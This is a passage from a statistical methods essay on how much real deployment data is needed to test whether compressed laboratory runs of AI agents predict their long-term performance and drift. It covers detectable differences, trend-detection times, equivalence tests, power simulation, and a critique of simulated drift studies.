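General labels are a poor substitute for this reasoning. The psychologist Jacob Cohen called effects of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 standard deviations small, medium and large. But Bloom cites evidence that a full year of elementary school raises test scores by only about 0.25 standard deviations, and few parents would consider that gain unimportant. The label also depends on which standard deviation the analyst divides by. The invented gap of 1.5 points is 0.75 times the standard deviation between days and 1.5 times the one between runs.

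The operator has to set the target before anyone looks at the data. Once people know the gap is 1.5 points, a laboratory that wants to keep its runs can argue that only gaps above 2.0 matter, and a critic can argue for a threshold of 1.0.

She should choose between a one-sided and a two-sided test at the same time. Bloom (1995) argues for a one-sided test when only a result in one direction would change the decision the study informs. That suits an operator who worries only that real agents do worse than the runs, but a laboratory that would also correct overly pessimistic runs needs a two-sided test.

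### Detecting a difference in level

The minimum detectable difference is 2.80 standard errors for a two-sided test at the 5 percent level with 80 percent power. The test detects a mismatch if the estimated gap is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true mismatch is D, 80 percent of estimates lie above D minus 0.84 standard errors. For those estimates to reach the threshold, D must be at least 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors.

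With k real deployments of n days each and R compressed runs, the squared standard error has three parts:

SE² = L/(kn) + ω²/k + s²/R

- L/(kn) is the noise within the histories. The long-run variance L is 16, so one 180-day history contributes 0.09.
- ω²/k is the between-run variance. The lasting differences between agents have a variance of 0.91.
- s²/R is the laboratory's error. The run means have a standard deviation s of 1.0, so twenty runs contribute 0.05.

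For one 180-day deployment, the sum is 1.05 and the standard error is 1.02, which gives a minimum detectable difference of 2.9 points. Lasting differences between agents account for 87 percent of the sum.

The multiplier of 2.80 assumes that the analyst knows the variances. If she estimates them, the two numbers in the sum come from a t distribution. Bloom notes that the multiplier stays near 2.8 above about 20 degrees of freedom and grows below that. With twenty runs, she has 19 degrees of freedom, and the multiplier is 2.09 + 0.86, or 2.95. If she distrusts the laboratory's figure and estimates the variation from four deployments alone, she has three degrees of freedom, and the multiplier is about 4.2.

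The last three columns give the minimum detectable difference in percentage points.

| Real data | Standard error | Variances known | Variance estimated from twenty runs | Variance estimated from the deployments alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 deployment, 30 days | 1.22 | 3.4 | 3.6 | Impossible |
| 1 deployment, 180 days | 1.02 | 2.9 | 3.0 | Impossible |
| 1 deployment, unlimited days | 0.98 | 2.7 | 2.9 | Impossible |
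| 2 deployments, 180 days | 0.74 | 2.1 | 2.2 | More than 10 |
| 4 deployments, 180 days | 0.55 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 8 deployments, 180 days | 0.42 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

One deployment can't reliably reveal the 2.0-point mismatch that would change the operator's decision, however long it runs. *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) describes the same limit in medical trials that assign whole groups to a treatment. One planned trial, with 40 teams of midwives, aimed to raise the share of mothers breastfeeding at six weeks from 40 to 50 percent. If the correlation between women with the same team was 0.005, 22 women per team would be enough to detect that rise. But similar trials had found correlations as high as 0.07. At that value, no number of women per team would be enough, and the smallest detectable rise would be about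 12 points.

In the invented example, two days far apart in one agent's history have a correlation of 0.91/4.91, or 0.19, so the limit is more severe. An operator with a total of 720 days of audits can detect a smaller difference by spreading them over several agents. If the variances are known, the minimum detectable difference is 2.8 points with one agent audited for 720 days, 1.5 with four agents audited for 180 days each, and 0.9 with 24 agents audited for 30 days each. But 30-day histories can't show what happens in the sixth month, which is usually the reason for simulating a long deployment.

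With one real history, increasing the number of compressed runs from twenty to a thousand would lower the minimum detectable difference only from 3.0 to 2.8 points. With eight real histories, error from the laboratory runs makes up more than a quarter of the squared standard error, so extra runs become worthwhile.

If the conclusion is only about the operator's own agent, the between-run term does not apply, and 180 days of data could be enough to detect a difference of about 1.0 point.

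A mismatch below the minimum detectable difference can still produce a significant result, as MDRC's *Why Estimates Below the Minimum Detectable Effect Can Be Statistically Significant* explains. If the true mismatch were 1.5 points, we would detect it from one 180-day history a little under 30 percent of the time. But an estimated gap is significant only if it reaches about 2.1 points, so nearly every significant result would overstate the true mismatch by at least 0.6 points. MDRC, a research organisation that evaluates social programmes, suggests reporting both the minimum detectable effect and the estimate with its interval. For the invented agent, the report would give an estimated gap of 1.5 points, a 95 percent interval from −0.6 to 3.6, and a minimum detectable difference of 3.0.

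### How long a drift takes to show

An agent's lasting difference in level doesn't affect its slope, so a single history can be more informative about drift than about level. Burlig, Preonas and Woerman (2019), in *Panel Data and Experimental Design*, make a similar point about experiments that measure the same people before and after a treatment. A change is easier to detect when each person's earlier and later measurements resemble each other more closely.

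Atmospheric scientists have a formula for how long they must watch before a trend becomes detectable. Tiao, Reinsel and colleagues (1990), in *Effects of autocorrelation and temporal sampling schemes on estimates of trend*, examined how the length and autocorrelation of a record affect the precision of a trend. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, credit them with the formula and developed it further. It assumes a straight-line trend with AR(1) noise around it. If σ is the standard deviation of the daily noise, the slope estimated from n days has a standard error of about

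√12 × σ × √((1 + φ)/(1 − φ)) / n^(3/2).

The exponent is 3/2 instead of the usual 1/2 because a longer record adds more days and also spreads them further apart. If the daily drift b has to be 2.8 standard errors, the required number of days is

n* = [(2.8 × √12 × σ/b) × √((1 + φ)/(1 − φ))]^(2/3).

Weatherhead and colleagues use 3.3 instead of 2.8 because they want 90 percent power. Their formula has no √12 because it combines monthly data with a trend per year, so the factors of 12 cancel.

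Suppose the invented agent's rate rises by 0.5 points every 30 days, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points around the trend.

| Autocorrelation | Days needed, 80 percent power | Rise by then, in points | Days needed, 90 percent power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 111 | 1.8 | 123 |
| 0.6 | 176 | 2.9 | 196 |
| 0.9 | 295 | 4.9 | 329 |

At an autocorrelation of 0.6, the agent's rate will have risen by almost 3 points before the test is likely to detect the drift. A drift half as fast would take 1.6 times as long to detect, or about 280 days.

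Auditing more often within the same period would barely help. Tiao and colleagues found that the precision of trend estimates depends little on whether scientists measure every day or less often, provided they measure at regular intervals. In the invented example, auditing every second day instead of every day would lengthen the wait from 176 to 179 days, because the skipped days would mostly duplicate information from neighbouring days. Auditing once a week would lengthen it to 216 days and cut the number of audits by more than 80 percent. The auditors could use the time saved to audit a second deployment.

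The choice of what to score matters more. Weatherhead and colleagues estimated that detecting a trend of 5 percent per decade in ultraviolet radiation would take 15 to 24 years across 14 American stations, including 16 years in Tucson and 20 in Detroit. But they expected a larger trend in Detroit than in Tucson, and detecting the expected trends would take 26 years in Detroit and 30 in Tucson. An analyst choosing among measures of an agent's behaviour should likewise compare the expected drift with the noise. If one measure drifts half as fast as another but has a quarter of the noise, detecting its drift would take 63 percent as long.

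The formula treats the autocorrelation as known. For ozone measurements from Tateno in Japan, it gives a wait of 13.6 years. If the autocorrelation came from two years of monthly data, however, the 95 percent interval for that wait would run from 9 to 20 years. To get the limits, Weatherhead and colleagues divide and multiply n* by e^B, where

B = 4/(3√M) × √((1 + φ)/(1 − φ))

and M is the number of observations behind the estimate of φ. For the invented agent, an estimate from 30 days would put the wait anywhere between 108 and 286 days. An estimate from 180 days would narrow this to between 144 and 214, by which time the test might already have detected the drift.

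An operator's edit increases the amount of history needed, because the analyst has to estimate the jump it causes as well as the slope. An edit halfway through the record doubles the standard error of the slope and raises the requirement from 176 days to about 280. An edit a quarter or three quarters of the way through raises it to about 230 days.

Atmospheric scientists reduce this loss by running an old and a new instrument side by side for a while, which gives a separate estimate of the jump. In one calculation by Weatherhead and colleagues for a ten-year record with a jump in the middle, a good separate estimate cut the slope's standard error from 1.8 to 1.2 times its value without a jump. If an operator changes the scoring rule, auditors can estimate the jump by scoring some old days under both rules. If the operator changes the agent, she can keep a copy of the old version working for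 a few weeks.

All these waits are for distinguishing a drift from no drift. To show that the real drift differs from the drift in the compressed runs, the analyst also has to allow for differences in slope between runs. Suppose each agent with this setup drifts at its own lasting speed, and these speeds have a standard deviation of 0.1 points per 30 days. A mismatch of 0.5 points per 30 days then takes about 200 days to detect. If the standard deviation is 0.2, the analyst cannot detect a mismatch smaller than 0.57 points per 30 days from one deployment, however long it runs. With four deployments, the analyst could detect a mismatch of 0.5 in about 140 days.

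### Showing that the runs match

An equivalence test requires more data than many operators would expect. To pass, the 90 percent interval must fit within the margin of 2.0 points, and it extends 1.645 standard errors to each side of the estimate. For an 80 percent chance of passing when the true difference is zero, the estimate can be too high 10 percent of the time and too low another 10 percent, which adds 1.28 standard errors. The margin must therefore be at least 2.93 standard errors, so the standard error can't exceed 0.68 points.

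With one deployment, the standard error never falls below 0.98, however long the history. Even if the laboratory's average were exactly right, a 180-day history would establish equivalence within 2 points only 24 percent of the time, and an unlimited history only 31 percent. One deployment is therefore too few to show equivalence reliably. At least three are needed, even if the true difference is zero.

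| True difference | Deployments of 180 days needed to show equivalence within 2.0 points |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 4 |
| 1.0 | 9 |
| 1.5 | Impossible with twenty compressed runs |

In the last row, the laboratory's standard error of 0.22 is already too large to detect a true difference so close to the margin. The table assumes a normal distribution and known variances. If the operator estimates the variation from the deployments alone, the number in the first row rises from three to five.

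About 40 days of history would usually be enough to show that her own agent's long-run rate is within 2 points of the laboratory's average, if the two are equal.

### Simulating the whole study

The formulas assume that the analyst knows the variances, that the scores have a convenient distribution and that no days are missing. J-PAL, a research network that runs field trials on poverty, recommends simulation for complex designs and for small samples in which the usual distributional assumptions may fail. A study of three agents fits both descriptions. The following procedure is a proposal for such a study:

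1. Write down the whole analysis, including the variance estimate, the cut-off and the treatment of missing days and operator edits.
2. Give each unknown input a range of plausible values instead of a single one.
3. Draw one value for each input, and use these values to simulate twenty compressed runs and the planned number of real histories.
4. Run the planned analysis with no mismatch in the simulated data, and record whether it reports one.
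5. Add the smallest mismatch that matters to the real histories, and run the analysis again.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 about 2,000 times. The share of detections in step 4 is the false alarm rate, and the share in step 5 is the power, to within about two percentage points.
7. Report both figures for the worst plausible inputs as well as the average.

In step 2, the minimum detectable difference for the level of one 180-day deployment depends far more on the unknown ratio of the real between-deployment standard deviation to the laboratory's than on the autocorrelation. Increasing the ratio from 0.75 to 3 raises the minimum detectable difference from 2.3 to 8.1 points, while increasing the autocorrelation from 0.4 to 0.8 raises it only from 2.8 to 3.0 points.

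Step 4 is needed to detect false alarms, which a power calculation alone would not show. When real deployments vary 1.5 times as much as the laboratory runs, a test that assumes the laboratory variation raises a false alarm about one time in six, even though its 72 percent power against a mismatch of 2.9 points sounds acceptable.

For the dependence in step 3, a widely used formula in economics assumes that any two measurements of the same person are equally correlated, however far apart they are. Burlig and colleagues tested this formula on simulated and real data in which nearby measurements were more alike, and found that it made short studies much larger than necessary and long studies much too small. *PCPANEL*, by Burlig, Preonas and Woerman, provides software that simulates experiments from an existing dataset, so users don't have to choose a dependence model.

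A laboratory could borrow this idea by treating one compressed run as the real history, adding 2.0 points to every day, and comparing it with the other nineteen. Repeating this for each run keeps the bad spells and skewed scores that an equation might miss. But these stand-in histories would vary exactly as much as the laboratory's runs do, so the exercise can't show what happens if real deployments vary more. ICES's *Power calculations*, a help page for marine monitoring, warns that simulating the power of a time series often requires more information than the data can supply. It uses simple assumptions and a standard test for a linear trend instead. For agents, the missing information is mostly how much real deployments differ.

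### Pilots and simulated drift studies

Researchers often use a small pilot to estimate the size of the effect they plan to detect. Suppose a 30-day pilot with one agent shows a gap of 3.0 points, with a standard error of 1.2. The true mismatch could plausibly be anywhere within two standard errors of that estimate, from 0.6 to 5.4 points. Operators are also more likely to follow up a pilot that shows a large gap, so the pilots that lead to full studies tend to overstate the mismatch.

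Overestimating the mismatch leads to a study that is far too small. An operator who expects a mismatch of 2.0 points would plan for three deployments. If the true mismatch is 1.0 point, she would need thirteen, and her study of three has a power of 37 percent.

A pilot is more useful for estimating noise. Bloom recommends taking the variance from a careful search of closely related studies, and a pilot of the same agent is about as close as a study can get. It gives a fair estimate of the day-to-day standard deviation and a rougher estimate of the autocorrelation, but no estimate of the variation between agents.

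Published simulations can be even more misleading as a source of effect sizes. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) covers 847 simulated workflows in which several agents divide up office, financial or compliance tasks over the equivalent of 3 to 18 months. It reports that task success was 87.3 percent in stable systems and 50.6 percent in drifting ones (p < 0.001), and that detectable drift began after a median of 73 interactions.

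However, these workflows come from a simulation that represents the models by "behavioral characteristics", and Rath describes the results as projected. He set the correct answers through the simulation's parameters, so the size of the drop reflects his assumptions. The small p-value adds no evidence, because simulating more workflows could make it arbitrarily small.

The comparison between drifting and stable systems is also partly circular. Rath reports that drifting systems needed 0.98 human interventions per task and stable ones 0.31, but how often humans have to intervene is one of the 12 components of the index he uses to classify the systems.

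The paper's limitations section describes the data as coming from enterprise applications in financial services and mentions observation windows of up to 18 months, which suggests that real systems were observed. However, the methods section describes only simulated systems. The paper may be useful as a list of ways agents could drift, but it doesn't provide a measured rate of drift.

An operator who plans for a fall from 87.3 to 50.6 percent would badly underestimate the data she needs if the real fall were much smaller. Detecting a fall that large takes about 21 independent tasks in each period, while detecting a 5-point fall takes about 800. Dependence between tasks would raise both numbers.

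AgingBench is a better source because Zhu and colleagues ran real language models through their simulated timelines, so they measured the size of the decline rather than setting it themselves. But using AgingBench to plan a study of real deployments would assume part of what the study is supposed to test.

### Gaining information without waiting

Three additions can make the same months of history more informative. The table applies them to the invented example, assuming known variances and the other conditions explained below.

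| Addition | Quantity | Without it | With it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probes | Days to detect a drift of 0.5 points per 30 days | 176 | 88 | Done in laboratory runs, proposed for real deployments |
| A parallel twin | Detectable difference in level after 180 days | 2.9 points | 2.1 points | The AI Village ran a twin, but without a formal test |
| Runs restarted from the real memory on day 90 | Detectable difference in level over days 91 to 180 | 3.0 points | 1.8 points | Proposal |

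Fixed probes help because their tasks stay the same. In the variant where half of the daily variance comes from the week's task, the task accounts for seven eighths of the long-run variance because it affects seven days in a row. A daily probe that removes the task variance and leaves the other noise unchanged halves the time needed to detect a drift. It helps little in detecting a difference in level, because the main obstacle there is variation between agents. The halving also assumes that the drift affects the probe tasks as much as ordinary work. An agent that becomes careless only with difficult customers might still answer the probes perfectly.

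The laboratory can give its simulated agents the same probes, and AgingBench suggests how to learn more from each answer. Zhu and colleagues asked the agent every question under three conditions: the agent searched its own memory as usual, a perfect search gave it the relevant notes from that memory, or it received the original evidence from its past conversations. An agent that fails with its own search but succeeds with a perfect one has kept the fact but can't find it. Real and simulated agents with the same score might fail at different stages, and comparing results across the three conditions would reveal that mismatch. With a real deployment, somebody would first have to find the original evidence in the log.

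A twin is a second agent that runs at the same time. The AI Village, for example, ran a second Claude Opus 4.5 in scaffolding based on Claude Code, a coding tool. The operators compared the two only informally, but formal scoring would not have made the comparison sensitive. If two agents differ by as much as those in the invented example, comparing one agent per scaffold can reliably detect only differences of about 4.0 points or more.

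A twin used to check compressed runs should have the same setup as the original but its own customers. It then counts as a second deployment and lowers the minimum detectable difference from 2.9 to 2.1 points. If shared influences give the two agents' averages a correlation of 0.5, the minimum is 2.5 points. One twin is not enough to estimate how much agents vary, because the 95 percent interval for their standard deviation would run from about half the estimate to 32 times it.

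Twins may be affordable. Binksmith puts the Village's computing and infrastructure at roughly $10,000 a month for more than 15 agents working 20 hours a week. At that rate, running a twin for six months would cost at most about $4,000, not counting the auditors' time.

Restarted copies address the variation between agents more directly. A compressed run normally starts with an empty memory, but the laboratory could load the real agent's saved memory from day 90, simulate days 91 to 180 twenty times, and compare the results with what the real agent did on those days. Any habit stored in the agent's memory by day 90 would then also be present in the runs, and would cancel out of the comparison. The table relies on a guess that three quarters of the lasting variation between agents is in memory by that day. The laboratory could estimate this fraction by restarting its own runs in the same way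 and measuring how much the copies of each run diverge.

If the operator saved the memory every month, one history could provide several such tests. Their results would not be fully independent, because a bad spell in one month can last into the next.

Restarting a real agent is harder than restarting a simulated one. The operator must keep the agent's copies away from real inboxes so that customers don't get messages from twenty agents at once. The simulator also has to take over partway through the work and simulate customers who remember what the agent promised them last week.

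A restarted run also tests only part of the simulation. It can show that the laboratory correctly predicts days 91 to 180 for an agent with this memory, but not that a run starting from nothing would produce similar memories. Tests of an agent nobody has deployed yet depend on producing such memories from nothing.
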